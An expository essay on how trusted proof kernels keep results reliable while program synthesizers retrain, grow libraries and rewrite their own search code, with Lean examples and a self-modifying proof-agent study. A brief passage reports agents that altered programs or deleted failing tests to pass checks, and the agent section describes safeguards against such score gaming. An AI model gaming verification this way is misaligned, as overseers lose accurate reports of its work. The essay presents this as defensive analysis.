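# Trusted kernels and verification boundaries in self-modifying program synthesis systems

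## Program synthesis systems that change themselves

Program synthesis is the automatic production of a program from a description of what the program should do. Computer scientists have pursued it since the 1950s, and *Program Synthesis*, a survey by Gulwani, Polozov and Singh, reports that it has long been considered a holy grail. Everyday uses now include FlashFill in Microsoft Excel, which works out a small program from a few filled-in cells and applies it to the rest of the column, and large language models that write code from requests in plain English. A compiler also turns a description into a runnable program, but it applies translation rules in a set order. According to Solar-Lezama's *Introduction to Program Synthesis* (2018), a synthesizer differs mainly in that it searches many possible programs for one that meets the requirements.

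Some synthesizers also modify themselves as they go. They retrain the model that proposes programs, add functions to their own library, or rewrite the code that runs the search. These changes are usually meant to help them solve more tasks, and often do. But any confidence people had built up was in an earlier version of the system. One way to keep the results reliable is to keep a small checking program, called the trusted kernel, fixed and to count a result as verified only if the kernel has accepted it.

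### Specifications, libraries and search

A synthesizer starts from a specification, which may be an English sentence, a few input-output examples or a formal statement in logic. These differ considerably in how tightly they constrain the program. Sorting is the usual example of a formal specification. *Search-based Program Synthesis* (Alur, Singh and colleagues, 2018) specifies it by requiring that, for any input array A, the output B consists of exactly the same numbers as A and each entry of B is at most as large as the next. The specification doesn't include a sorting method, so the synthesizer has to find one.

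Alur and colleagues describe a search for a function that returns the larger of two integers x and y. The learner proposes an expression that is right on the inputs collected so far, and the verifier looks for any input on which the expression is wrong and adds it to the collection. The learner first proposes x, which fails on (0, 1), then y, which fails on (1, 0), and then the constant 1, which fails on (0, 0). The fourth candidate, x + y, is right on all three of these inputs but fails on (1, 1), where the sum is 2. The fifth, "if x ≤ y then y, otherwise x", passes because it is right on every input.

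Program synthesizers can gain a great deal by changing themselves, because the difficulty of blind search grows exponentially with program size. *DreamCoder* (Ellis, Wong et al., 2020) estimates this difficulty as roughly b^d, where d is the size of the program and b is the number of building blocks that look plausible at each step. The DreamCoder system reduces both. It keeps a library of reusable functions and adds fragments that recur in its own solutions, which makes later programs shorter and so lowers d. It also trains a neural network to predict, from a task's examples, which building blocks a solution will probably need, which lowers the effective b even as the library grows. After six rounds of learning, DreamCoder took under ten minutes to find a sorting program made of five function calls. Written in the system's original primitives, the same program has 32 calls, and brute-force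 search would need more than 10^72 years to find it.

### A sorter whose helper changes

An imaginary list synthesizer must write "sort". The specification is that for every input list, the output is ordered and is a permutation of the input, meaning it has the same elements, each appearing as many times as before. The synthesizer has already learned a helper, "insert", which puts a number in its place in an ordered list. With "insert" in the library, "sort" takes two lines. The code below follows *Insertion Sort*, a chapter of Software Foundations, an online textbook on proving programs correct. In the code, h :: t is a list whose first element is h and whose remainder is t.

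```
insert x []       = [x]
insert x (h :: t) = if x ≤ h then x :: h :: t
                    else h :: insert x t

sort []       = []
sort (h :: t) = insert h (sort t)
```

The helper's contract has a precondition, that the input list is already ordered, and a postcondition, that the result is ordered and contains all the old elements plus the new one. If a caller passes the unordered list [3, 1] and the number 2, the helper returns [2, 3, 1], but the caller is at fault for violating the precondition.

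Suppose the system keeps learning, and its next batch of tasks involves sets, such as listing the distinct page numbers for an index entry. These solutions are shorter with a version of "insert" that leaves the list unchanged when the number is already there, so the system stores it as version 2 under the same name.

The program "sort" builds its result from the right-hand end of the input. On [3, 1, 3] it inserts 3 into the empty list, then 1, which gives [1, 3], and then the other 3. Version 1 returns [1, 3, 3]. Version 2 returns [1, 3], which is still ordered but is no longer a permutation of the input. The code of "sort" is the same in both versions. The two versions agree on lists without repeats, so tests on [2, 1] and [5, 3, 4] would not reveal the difference.

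### Four things a system can change in itself

*Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, sorts the changes that coding agents make to themselves into changes to assets (tools, skills, memory), architecture (the code that governs execution) and model parameters. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) uses a similar list but puts prompts and memory in their own category. Neither has a separate category for the checker, the part that decides whether a candidate program meets its specification, but questions of assurance require one. Adding it gives four kinds of self-modification: changes to the model's weights, the library, the search or workflow code, and the checker.

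SOAR, described in *Self-Improving Language Models for Evolutionary Program Synthesis* (2025), retrains its language model on the programs it has tried, including failures. It reached 52% on the test tasks of ARC-AGI, a collection of abstract puzzles. Retraining changes the model's weights, the numbers it learns during training, so the same request can produce a different program afterward. If the old model had solved 95 out of 100 sorting tasks, that measurement would not apply to the retrained model, even though nothing a person could read in the system would look different. The problem is worse when the finished program itself calls a model each time it runs. Banerjee, Xu and colleagues (2026), who present a method for building such programs with guarantees in *SEVerA*, point out that any guarantee must then still hold after the parameters change.

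A change to the library can affect programs that nobody edited. In the sorter example, the old assurance about "sort" depended on the postcondition of "insert", which is different in version 2.

Search and workflow code determines which candidates the system tries, when it calls the checker and what it records as solved. In *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) let theorem-proving agents rewrite their own workflow for 15 generations. The best of the agents they evaluated solved 45.1% of a held-out set of competition-style problems, against 12.7% for the agent they started from, but one from the ninth generation solved only 11.9%. A loss like that shows up in the score, but an edit that skips the check or alters the problem can raise the score. Banerjee and colleagues cite earlier research in which agents asked to annotate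 a program so that it would pass verification changed the program instead, and agents asked to repair code deleted the failing tests. Li and colleagues keep verification and scoring outside the code that their agents can edit, and ignore what an agent reports about its own success.

When the checker changes, the meaning of "verified" changes too. Suppose the list synthesizer replaces its checker with a faster one that checks only that the output is ordered. A "sort" built with version 2 of "insert" now passes and gets the same label as the sound results from the week before. Some designers change the standard on purpose. Li and colleagues' Red Queen Gödel Machine evolves its evaluators along with its agents because it is meant for tasks that may have no fixed right answer. Mathematical proof, like sorting, has a fixed standard of correctness, so they leave their evaluator for proofs unchanged.

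### Tests and proofs

The candidate x + y passed three tests, but that does not show it is correct. Edsger Dijkstra made the general point in *On the reliability of programs*, using his university's computer as an example. Proving by testing that its multiplication instruction works would require multiplying every pair of 27-bit numbers, and there are 2^54 pairs. At 2^14 multiplications a second, that would take 2^40 seconds, or some 30,000 years. The tests people actually run cover a negligible sample of the possible inputs and can miss whole classes of critical cases. Dijkstra concluded that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence.

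The gap between passing tests and being correct is also large in practice. SWE-Bench Verified contains 500 real repair tasks from Python projects and counts a patch as correct if it passes the project's tests. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) ran stronger tests on 11,041 patches that had passed, all from the 30 highest-ranked AI agents. The stronger tests rejected 2,184 of them, about one in five, and the top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. In one task, the agents had to give a database password to another program, which accepts only text. The original test used a text password, so it missed the error in 25 patches that left out the conversion to text and would have failed on a password stored as a number. The stronger tests are also finite, so patches that passed them may still be wrong.

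A proof covers every input at once, by reasoning about how the program is built. In the notation of Banerjee and colleagues, the thing to prove about a program f is

∀x. Φ(x) ⇒ Ψ(x, f(x)),

where Φ is the precondition and Ψ the postcondition: for every input that satisfies Φ, the input and output together satisfy Ψ. For "sort" there is no precondition, and Ψ is "ordered, and a permutation of the input".

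Half of that rests on a fact about the helper, which the 2020 version of *Insertion Sort* sets as an exercise named insert_perm: inserting x into a list gives a permutation of x together with that list. The proof is by induction on the list. If the list is empty, the result is [x], and the claim holds. If the list is h :: t and x ≤ h, the helper puts x at the front, and the claim holds again. Otherwise it keeps h and inserts x into t. The claim already holds for the shorter list t, so it also holds for h :: t. This proves the claim for lists of any length. The same argument fails for version 2 when x = h, because the result is one element short. The other half of the specification, that the output is ordered, can be proved for both versions.

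Proofs used to take far more labour than tests, which was a good practical reason for doing without them, but that reason has weakened a great deal. In *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026) turned the specifications of 1,007 competition-style Rust programs into 1,325 theorems. The model Claude Opus 5.5 proved all of them in about 35 hours, at a median of 3.4 minutes and $1.20 per proof. The best model in the benchmark's own May 2026 results scored 13.95%, though on harsher terms (a single attempt, in a different proof system). The programs are small, and the result still relies partly on testing. The theorems are about translations of the Rust programs into Lean, a language for writing programs and proofs, and part of the evidence that the translations are faithful is that 19,555 test runs gave the same output in both versions.

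### What a proof assistant does

Lean is a proof assistant, as is Rocq (formerly Coq), which the *Insertion Sort* chapter uses for its code. A person or a model states a theorem and writes a proof, usually as a short script of instructions such as "do induction on the list" or "simplify". Metaprograms, which are code that builds proofs or programs, run the script and produce a proof term, a complete formal proof written as data with every step explicit. The kernel then checks the term and accepts it only if each step follows the rules of the logic. According to *Elaboration and Compilation* in the Lean Language Reference, the kernel check comes after the translation from script to proof term partly to guard against bugs in that translation.

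The script and the metaprograms can therefore be as clumsy or elaborate as anyone likes. The Rocq Prover's manual presents it as an advantage that users can install complicated third-party proof tools without worrying about bugs in them, since the kernel has to check what they produce. *Trust*, an online explanation of what Lean's users rely on, classes all such tools as untrusted code. The kernel is small enough for people to inspect and to reimplement independently. A learned model needs no special treatment, because it is one more source of proofs that may be wrong.

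The verification boundary separates what the kernel has checked from what the system has only produced or assumed. In the list synthesizer, "sort" with version 1 of its helper is inside the boundary once the kernel has accepted a proof that it meets the specification. If the system then swaps in version 2 and resubmits the old proof, the kernel rejects it because the proof depends on a case that no longer holds. If nothing resubmits the proof, a user who calls "sort" gets [1, 3] from a program that uses version 2, while the name "sort" is still attached to a valid proof about version 1.

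Which assurances survive, then, when everything but the kernel changes?

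## What a trusted kernel is and why it can check work it did not produce

An assurance survives a change if it depends on nothing that changed. When the kernel accepts a proof, the resulting assurance depends only on the kernel, the statement and the proof itself, so it still holds if the model that wrote the proof is later changed or deleted.

### The kernel and the trusted base

A trusted kernel takes a formal statement and a proposed proof, and either accepts or rejects the proof. Lean's kernel also needs an environment, which is the collection of definitions, theorems and axioms it has already processed, because it can't check a proof about "insert" without the definition of "insert".

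The trusted base is everything that must work correctly for the kernel's verdict to be reliable. It includes the compiler that built the kernel, the operating system, the processor and the file that holds the statement. Some writers use "trusted base" and "kernel" interchangeably, and *Formal verification of the S-two AIR* (2026) gives "trusted computing base" as another name for the kernel. The difference matters a lot for a system that modifies itself, because such a system could leave the kernel unchanged and still rewrite the script that reads the kernel's verdict.

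A kernel doesn't have to be verified the way "sort" with version 1 of its helper is. Lean's official kernel, for example, is ordinary C++ code with no correctness proof of its own.

Kernels and test suites tend to err in opposite directions. A kernel that runs out of time on a valid proof rejects it, which loses a correct result but does not let a false one through. A test suite with too few tests lets wrong programs through.

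### Where the idea came from

Robin Milner's first proof checker, built at Stanford in the early 1970s for a logic called LCF, stored every step of every proof and kept running out of memory. At Edinburgh, Milner and his colleagues found a way to discard the steps. They designed a programming language, ML, in which users could write their own proof procedures, and gave it a special data type for theorems. Only a handful of functions can create a value of this type, and each carries out one inference rule of the logic. For example, one takes the theorems "A implies B" and "A" and returns the theorem "B". Users can write any proof procedure they like, and any theorem it produces must have come from these rules, because ML's type system allows no other way to create one. The drawback is that no proof remains for a second program to recheck, so the ML system itself is part of the trusted base.

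N. G. de Bruijn's Automath project, which began in Eindhoven in 1967, stored complete proofs. He wanted mathematicians to write them in a formal language that a simple program could check line by line. In the 1970s, L. S. van Benthem Jutting translated all of Edmund Landau's textbook on the foundations of analysis into this language, and the Automath checker verified it. Under what is now called the de Bruijn criterion, a proof system should output proofs that a small, independent program can check. Lean and Rocq both meet this criterion. Anybody who doubts Lean's kernel can write another one and run it on the same proof terms.

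Milner and de Bruijn were mostly protecting honest users from their own mistakes. George Necula's proof-carrying code, presented in 1997, lets a host computer safely run machine code from someone it has no reason to trust. The host first publishes a safety policy, such as "read only the memory you have been given". The sender supplies the program with a proof that it obeys the policy. The host then derives from the program's own instructions the logical formula that must be true for the program to be safe, and checks that the proof proves that formula.

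If an attacker alters the program in transit, the host derives a different formula. Either the original proof no longer proves that formula, or it still does and the altered program is also safe. The host needs no signature or information about the author. A self-modifying synthesizer is in much the same position as Necula's untrusted code producer, since its current model may have little in common with the one people came to trust last month.

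### One proof about "insert", step by step

In the sorter example, the claim to check is that inserting x into a list l gives a permutation of x :: l, the list with x put in front. In Lean, a statement is a type and a proof is a term of that type. *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) explains that just as a real number ρ has the type ℝ, a proof of ρ < 1 has the type "ρ < 1". To check a proof, the kernel computes the type of the term and compares it with the statement.

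The notation a ~ b means that a is a permutation of b. Four rules are enough here. In each rule, the term is on the left of the colon and its type is on the right.

```
refl l      :  l ~ l
skip h p    :  h :: a ~ h :: b             if p : a ~ b
swap x h t  :  h :: x :: t ~ x :: h :: t
trans p q   :  a ~ c                       if p : a ~ b and q : b ~ c
```

The proof term, slightly tidied, has the same shape as "insert" itself:

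```
insert_perm x []       = refl [x]
insert_perm x (h :: t) = if x ≤ h then refl (x :: h :: t)
                         else trans (skip h (insert_perm x t))
                                    (swap x h t)
```

The proof must have type insert x l ~ x :: l. For the empty list, this type is insert x [] ~ [x]. The kernel looks up the definition of "insert" and replaces insert x [] with [x], so the required type becomes [x] ~ [x], which is the type of refl [x]. If the list is h :: t and x ≤ h, the definition turns the left-hand side into x :: h :: t, which matches the right-hand side, so refl works again.

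In the remaining case the left-hand side becomes h :: insert x t, so the type needed is h :: insert x t ~ x :: h :: t. The kernel works from the inside of the term outwards:

- insert_perm x t has the type insert x t ~ x :: t.
- skip h puts h in front of both lists, which gives h :: insert x t ~ h :: x :: t.
- swap x h t has the type h :: x :: t ~ x :: h :: t.
- trans can join these two because the list in the middle is the same, and the result is the type needed.

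The proof cites itself for the shorter list t, which is valid only because t is shorter. Lean's kernel enforces this by deriving an induction rule from the definition of lists. The rule supplies the claim only for t, so a proof that cites itself for the same list cannot be written as a term.

If a model forgot the swap, the last branch would have the type `h :: insert x t ~ h :: x :: t`, with `h` and `x` in the wrong order on the right, and the kernel would reject the term. The kernel rejects the correct term for version 2 of `insert` because, when `x ≤ h`, that version unfolds to `if x = h then h :: t, else x :: h :: t`, which the kernel cannot match with `x :: h :: t`.

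A person or program had to come up with the induction, the split on x ≤ h and the swap, while the kernel only looked up definitions and compared expressions. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide to how Lean's checkers work, lists the core operations as working out a term's type, reducing an expression by computation, and testing whether two expressions are equal by definition.

### Five premises

Who wrote the term played no part in the check, so the argument for trusting the result can leave the producer out altogether. The argument does need five other things, and it needs them in every version of the system:

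1. The logic is consistent.
2. The kernel implements the logic correctly.
3. The system accepts nothing that has not passed the kernel.
4. The kernel runs as written, and nothing can alter it.
5. The statement that the kernel checks is the one that people meant.

Suppose the list synthesizer labels "sort" as verified. By premises 3 and 4, the real, unaltered kernel accepted a proof of some statement about "sort". By premise 2, the proof follows the rules of the logic, so by premise 1 the statement is true. By premise 5, the statement is that the output of "sort" is always an ordered permutation of its input. The system can retrain its model, grow its library and rewrite its search code without affecting this conclusion, as long as none of those changes affects any of the five premises.

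Premise 1 requires only that the logic be consistent, meaning that it cannot prove a contradiction. This is weaker than requiring it to prove only truths, but it is enough for specifications like the sorter's. Suppose the logic proved that "sort" is correct on every list, but "sort" was wrong on [3, 1, 3]. Running "sort" on that list inside the logic and comparing the output with the input would prove, in finitely many steps, that the theorem fails there. The logic would then prove both the claim and its opposite, which a consistent logic can't do, so there is no such list. The same reasoning covers every claim that a finite calculation would refute if it were false. Other claims need the stronger assumption that the logic proves only true statements.

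For Lean, the evidence for premise 1 is good but not quite complete. *Formal verification of the S-two AIR* explains that Lean's logic is only slightly stronger than Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics. Mario Carneiro showed in 2019 that this logic is consistent if a somewhat strengthened set theory is. But Lean 4 later added features to the kernel, and *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) reports that some of them change the theory enough that the 2019 proof no longer applies directly. Even if the logic is consistent, a self-modifying system can make false theorems provable by adding a false axiom to its library. Lean has a command that lists the axioms behind a theorem, and for ordinary mathematics it should list at most three standard ones.

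If premise 2 fails, the kernel has a soundness bug. *The Equational Theories Project* (2025), on a large algebra collaboration that used Lean, describes the most extreme symptom, a proof of the proposition "False" that the kernel certifies. Because every statement follows from a falsehood, one such proof is enough to prove anything. The paper also makes the point behind premise 5, that a correct proof of a flawed statement is mathematically meaningless.

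Premises 3 and 4 concern the system around the kernel. A workflow that records "solved" before the kernel has returned a result breaks premise 3, and a process with write access to the kernel's files can break premise 4. People using Lean by hand seldom think about either premise, but neither can be taken for granted in a system that rewrites its own search code.

The Lean Language Reference chapter *Validating a Lean Proof* gives nearly the same list of assumptions. It describes progressively stricter ways to check a proof. Even the strictest assumes that the logic is sound, no single bug affects all the checkers in use, the tool that runs the checkers works properly, the sandbox around the untrusted code holds, and the statement contains no human error. The strictest check is meant for proofs that might be deliberately misleading, and the chapter includes unreviewed AI-generated proofs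 in this category.

### How much has to work

Nanoda, an independent Lean checker written in Rust, has under 5,000 lines of code, so a patient programmer can read all of it. Someone who relies on Nanoda also relies on the Rust compiler, a library for arithmetic with very large numbers, the operating system and the hardware. They don't have to rely on the rest of Lean, because Nanoda reads a proof that Lean has exported to a file.

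Dafny, a programming language with built-in verification, and Verus, a verification tool for Rust, divide the work differently. The programmer writes a contract for each function, and the tool turns the code and the contract into a logical formula that amounts to "the precondition holds and the postcondition fails". It passes the formula to Z3, an SMT solver, which searches for values that make the formula true. If Z3 reports that no such values exist, the tool counts the function as verified. This is convenient because the solver finds most of the argument and the programmer only adds hints where it gets stuck. But in normal use the tools don't produce a proof term that a small program could recheck, so Z3's several hundred thousand lines of code and the translation from code to formula together act as the kernel. Premise 2 then covers all of that code.

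Lean users can also enlarge the trusted base for individual proofs. Some proofs are mostly calculation, such as a program that checks a million cases and returns "true". The kernel can do such calculations itself, but slowly. The native_decide tactic makes Lean compile the calculation to machine code, run it and add the result to the proof as an axiom. The kernel accepts the axiom without checking it, so the result is only as reliable as Lean's compiler.

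Compiled evaluation also depends on annotations in the library, which creates a particular problem for a system that learns its own library. Lean lets programmers attach a fast replacement to a function, which the compiler uses in place of the definition. Nothing checks that the two agree. Suppose "sort" has the correct definition, with version 1 of "insert", but the synthesizer has attached a faster replacement that drops duplicates. Compiled evaluation then yields an axiom that sort [3, 1, 3] equals [1, 3], while the kernel's own evaluation yields a proof that it equals [1, 3, 3]. Together, these imply "False" in a step or so. Carneiro describes the general feature as "unsound by design", and his checker doesn't support it. The risk is modest in a fixed library that people have vetted, but in a library that grows by learning, every such annotation is a piece of learned code inside the trusted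 base.

Since version 4.29, Lean has recorded each result that `native_decide` takes from compiled code as its own axiom with a recognisable name, so the command that lists axioms reveals it. Independent checkers still can't repeat the calculation, because they don't have Lean's compiler.

There are sensible uses. *Proof Checking Continuous Reachability* (2026) concerns proofs that a continuously changing system never reaches an unsafe state, where the evidence is a large body of numerical data. The project wrote a program, check, that examines a piece of evidence π for a claim Φ, and proved in Lean that

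∀π ∀Φ. check(π, Φ) = true ⇒ Φ is valid,

for claims in a certain class of safety properties. That proof had to go through only once. For each new claim the project then runs the compiled checker through native_decide. The reasoning stays with the kernel, and only the fact that the checker returned "true" rests on the compiler.

Relying on a verified program when it runs also means trusting compilers, even if its proof used no compiled code. The theorem about "sort" concerns its definition in Lean. Lean's compiler translates that definition into C, and a C compiler then produces the executable. As *Trust* points out, a user who extends the theorem to the executable relies on both translations.

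### What people have proved about kernels

Verifying the kernel as well can remove premise 2 from the list, but only up to a point. The notation E ⊢ p : S means that, by the rules of the logic, p is a proof of S in the environment E. A kernel is sound if it accepts p as a proof of S only when E ⊢ p : S, and complete if it accepts p whenever E ⊢ p : S. These are precise claims about a program, and a proof assistant can check proofs of them.

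The obstacle is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, by which a consistent logic of any real strength cannot prove its own consistency. A proof inside Lean that Lean's kernel never accepts a proof of "False" would amount to such a consistency proof. So anyone verifying a kernel must either assume premise 1 or derive it from something stronger. John Harrison showed how this works in 2006 with HOL Light, a proof assistant in the LCF tradition with a kernel of about 400 lines. Inside HOL Light, he could prove the consistency of its logic minus the axiom that provides an infinite set. To prove the whole logic consistent, he had to add a stronger axiom.

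Candle, a clone of HOL Light that Oskar Abrahamsson, Magnus Myreen and colleagues presented in 2022, has the most complete soundness theorem. It establishes that every theorem output by Candle's machine code is valid in higher-order logic, the logic HOL Light uses. Users write their own proof procedures in ML inside the same program, so the result also covers Milner's protected type, which prevents user code from forging theorems. The result still depends on a set theory strong enough to interpret the logic, the correctness of HOL4 (the proof assistant that checked the proof), and a processor and operating system that behave as the formal model describes. Its completeness is partly due to the simplicity of Candle's logic.

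Rocq's logic is much richer. In *Correct and Complete Type Checking and Certified Erasure for Coq, in Coq*, Matthieu Sozeau and colleagues in the MetaRocq project proved a checker for Rocq's kernel sound and complete with respect to a formal specification of the logic. The checker leaves out the module system, a form of polymorphism, and η-conversion, a rule that treats a function f as equal to "the function that sends x to f x". Carneiro notes that MetaRocq therefore can't yet check Rocq's own standard library, though work on η-conversion is under way. Because of Gödel's theorem, the project has to assume that every computation in the logic ends. According to Carneiro, it also assumes that Rocq correctly tests whether recursive definitions, such as "insert", call themselves only on smaller arguments.

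Carneiro took the opposite route with Lean4Lean, building a full checker first and leaving the proof of its correctness for later. The checker is written in Lean and handles all of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library. It originally took about 30% longer than the official kernel. The proofs now cover the main body of the type checker, meaning the functions that infer types, reduce expressions and compare them. They don't yet cover inductive types or the step that adds a new definition or theorem to the environment. Carneiro calls that step the most significant omission because the kernel is unusable without it. Lists and the permutation relation are both inductive types, so checking the proof about "insert" still relies largely on the unverified part.

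The theory has gaps too. The verification depends on the claim that any two types of the same term are equal. Carneiro's 2019 thesis gave a proof, but the proof contained an error, so the claim is a conjecture again, although the consistency argument doesn't depend on it. The unfinished verification has still exposed a soundness bug in Lean, when an attempt to prove one small function correct failed because the function was wrong.

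The Lean Kernel Arena, a public benchmark, tests Lean checkers on 97 invalid proofs and 150 valid ones. In late November 2026, Lean4Lean rejected all the invalid proofs but also rejected 7 valid ones, and it checked Mathlib in 40 minutes, compared with 34 for the official kernel. The Lean Language Reference describes Lean4Lean as partially verified and lists two other kernels as verified, con-leche (written in Lean) and con-ron (written in Rust). All three now ship with Lean. In the arena, con-leche and con-ron gave no wrong answers, but each declined nine of the 247 proofs.

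### Seventeen million lines

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, from 1859, concerns where the zeros of a certain function lie, and much of what mathematicians know about the distribution of prime numbers depends on it. Alpöge published the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean, without a conventional paper. *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, in the Hindustan Times, reports him saying that a printout would be far too long for any human to check. The proof has more than 3,400 times as many lines as Nanoda.

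A day later the Lean Focused Research Organization, the non-profit that develops Lean, and the Mathlib Initiative, which supports its library, announced that they had full confidence in the proof. TASR's *Experti potvrdili dôkaz Riemannovej hypotézy matematika L. Alpögeho* summarises their statement, which bears on several of the five premises. Dozens of people had independently built the library and obtained the same proof file. Several checkers written in different programming languages had then examined that file instead of the source code, so malicious code in the source could not interfere. TecnoAndroid's *Ipotesi di Riemann, la dimostrazione con Claude passa i test Lean* reports that Nanoda accepted all 1,484,729 declarations.

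*Гипотеза Римана* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, draws on a log kept by Andrew Sutherland of MIT. All 175,187 modules compiled without errors, and Lean4Lean accepted them all. On November 22 the official kernel was still checking the exported file a second time, but no completed check had found a fault.

These people had to read the statement but did not have to follow the argument, and Alpöge himself says he had fallen far behind Claude by the end. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes the work that gave Mathlib a formal version of the Riemann hypothesis. The Lean and Mathlib communities compared Alpöge's formulation with the accepted mathematical one, and two separate tools confirmed that the five main theorems in the library match their intended statements. A kernel could not have checked the statement this way, because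 it has no access to the intended meaning of the hypothesis.

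## Checking every output while the system that produces it changes

The simplest verification boundary surrounds only the finished output. The system may search, guess or rewrite itself in any way, and the checker examines only what it produces. This approach, called output checking, is older than self-modifying systems. *A Framework for the Verification of Certifying Computations* (Alkassar, Böhme and colleagues, 2013) describes algorithms that return each answer with a witness, extra data that lets a simple checker confirm that the answer is right.

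Suppose a program reports that the greatest common divisor of 84 and 36 is 12, and supplies the numbers 1 and −2 as its witness. The checker confirms that 12 divides both inputs and that 12 = 1 × 84 + (−2) × 36. Any number that divides both 84 and 36 also divides the right-hand side, so it divides 12 and can't be larger than 12. If the program had answered 6, the checker would have rejected it with any witness, because every sum of multiples of 84 and 36 is a multiple of 12.

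With Φ for the precondition and Ψ for the postcondition, as before, and C for the checker, the theorem behind such a check is

∀x, y, w. Φ(x) and C(x, y, w) = accept ⇒ Ψ(x, y).

The theorem has no symbol for the program that found the answer y and the witness w, so if someone replaces that program with a faster algorithm or a neural network, the theorem still holds without a new proof. The theorem doesn't guarantee an answer, because the program could return a useless witness for every input, and the checker would reject them all.

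Alkassar and colleagues proved their checkers correct, and in doing so exposed a bug in one of them. That checker was for a program in LEDA, a widely used library of graph algorithms, that finds the largest possible matching in a graph (a set of edges with no endpoints in common). The program's description and code fill 15 pages. Its checker fits on one page, but it never tested whether the edges in the matching belonged to the graph.

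In a program synthesizer, y is a program and w is the proof term. The divisor checker must run again for every pair of numbers, but the kernel checks the proof about "sort" only once, and the result holds for every list.

### Rewriting a solver and retraining a model

A SAT solver decides whether any assignment of true and false to the variables of a logical formula makes the formula true. If it finds one, a checker can substitute the values into the formula, but if none exists, the solver has to supply a proof. In *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025) let language-model agents rewrite entire SAT solvers, tens of thousands of lines of C and C++, over 70 cycles. Automatic checks removed 11 variants that crashed on some of the test formulas, 4 that failed validation of their answers or proofs, and 9 that were much slower than before. The best remaining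 solver solved 347 problems from the 2025 SAT Competition, compared with 334 for that year's winner on the same machines.

Proof checking gives assurance about individual answers, so anyone who runs the winning solver with checking turned off can rely only on the solver's track record.

Output checking also works when a model's weights change. In *Propose, Solve, Verify* (Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025), one model invents specifications for Rust programs and a second model tries to meet them. Verus checks each attempt, and in each round the second model is retrained on solutions that passed. The training uses only accepted solutions because Verus sometimes rejects correct programs, and learning from failures would penalize the model for those. In one test, on problems different from those that seeded the training, the retrained model solved 25.3% at the first attempt, compared with 11.0%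 for a model retrained without the invented specifications. Accepted programs from either retrained model have the same assurance, which depends on the soundness of Verus and its solver Z3.

### A proof agent that rewrites its own workflow

The Lean agents that Li and colleagues ran for 15 generations change much more of themselves. Their design borrows from the Darwin Gödel Machine and Hyperagents, two earlier systems in which agents edit their own code and testing determines which versions survive. A fixed runtime contains Lean, the scoring, the benchmark and the code that validates the agents' records. A mutable workspace contains the proof workflow, the prompts, the tools and the code that proposes the next round of edits. The first agent, the seed, makes one attempt at each proof and checks it once, so anything more elaborate in later agents must have come from evolution.

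The runtime checks whether an agent's code works separately from whether the agent has proved anything. A rewritten agent must first pass basic tests, which confirm that its code runs and returns data in the expected form. It then enters the evaluation, where it returns a status flag, a proof and a "proof context" (a record of the claims and lemmas it used) for each task. Passing the basic tests doesn't mark any theorem as solved, so an agent that always returned "ok" with an empty proof could pass them but would score zero.

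Six measures keep the scoring honest:

- The runtime ignores the status flag. It puts the task statement together with the returned proof and runs Lean on them itself.
- It rejects top-level Lean commands inside a returned proof, so an agent can't declare an easier theorem and prove that one.
- It marks an item in the proof context as solved only after Lean has verified the evidence for that item.
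- It protects its own files and the verifier's configuration, reverts or rejects any change to them, and records the change.
- It runs the agents' code in separate processes on a copy of the workspace, and never loads that code into the trusted process.
- It rejects proofs that contain "sorry" or "admit", the placeholders that Lean users put where part of a proof is missing.

Ignoring the flag, checking the context and refusing placeholders all support premise 3, that the system accepts only what has passed the kernel. The protected files and separate processes support premise 4, that nothing can alter the kernel. The ban on top-level commands covers part of premise 5 by keeping the statement fixed, but people must judge whether the benchmark's formal statement captures the original problem.

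### Fifteen generations

The agents evolved against 76 active tasks. At the start these were 27 one-step warm-up lemmas, 46 competition-style problems from the miniF2F collection and 3 problems from PutnamBench, which draws on a university mathematics contest. The seed solved 28 of them. Li and colleagues tested selected agents on 244 other miniF2F problems, which they never used for selection.

The active tasks can get harder during the run. A weak agent fails almost all hard tasks, so selection can't separate slightly better versions from worse ones, while an easy set soon stops being informative. After each generation, if the best agent has solved more than 30% of the tasks, the runtime retires up to six that every agent in that generation solved. Each replacement comes from the next difficulty level if the best agent solves at least 70% of the tasks on the current level, and otherwise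 from the same level.

A score of 40% on hard tasks shows more ability than 40% on easy ones, so the runtime multiplies scores by a difficulty coefficient c to make them comparable. When the task set changes, it tests the best agent on both the old and new sets and multiplies c by the old score divided by the new one. If the agent solves 39% of the old set and 32% of the new one, c goes from 1 to 0.39 / 0.32 ≈ 1.22. The agent's adjusted score on the new set is then 0.32 × 1.22 = 0.39, the same as before. By the end of the run, c had reached 3.17.

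This scale was fairly unreliable. Agent c12, from generation 2, solved 61.8% of the active tasks when c was 1.11, for an adjusted score of 0.69. Agent c52, from generation 9, solved 32.9% when c was 2.07, for an adjusted score of 0.68. Yet c12 solved more than three times as many held-out problems as c52. Each update of c is based on one agent's results on 76 tasks, and the errors multiply from one generation to the next.

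| Agent | Held-out problems solved (of 244) | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Seed | 31 | 12.7% |
| Generation 2 (c12) | 95 | 38.9% |
| Generation 9 (c52) | 29 | 11.9% |
| Generation 13 (c99) | 99 | 40.6% |
| Generation 15 (c144) | 110 | 45.1% |
| Fixed tasks, best agent | 78 | 32.0% |
| Fixed tasks, other agent tested | 65 | 26.6% |

The last two rows come from a comparison run in which the 76 tasks never changed. Li and colleagues attribute its lower scores to weak selection pressure once the agents had mastered a stable subset of the tasks. That may be right, but the evidence is weak. Each condition had a single run, and the researchers tested nine agents from the evolving run but only two from the fixed one, which gave the evolving run more chances at a high score. The model's answers also varied somewhat between runs, even at its most deterministic setting. The rise from 31 problems to 110 is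 much too large for these effects to explain, but the gap between 110 and 78 is less reliable.

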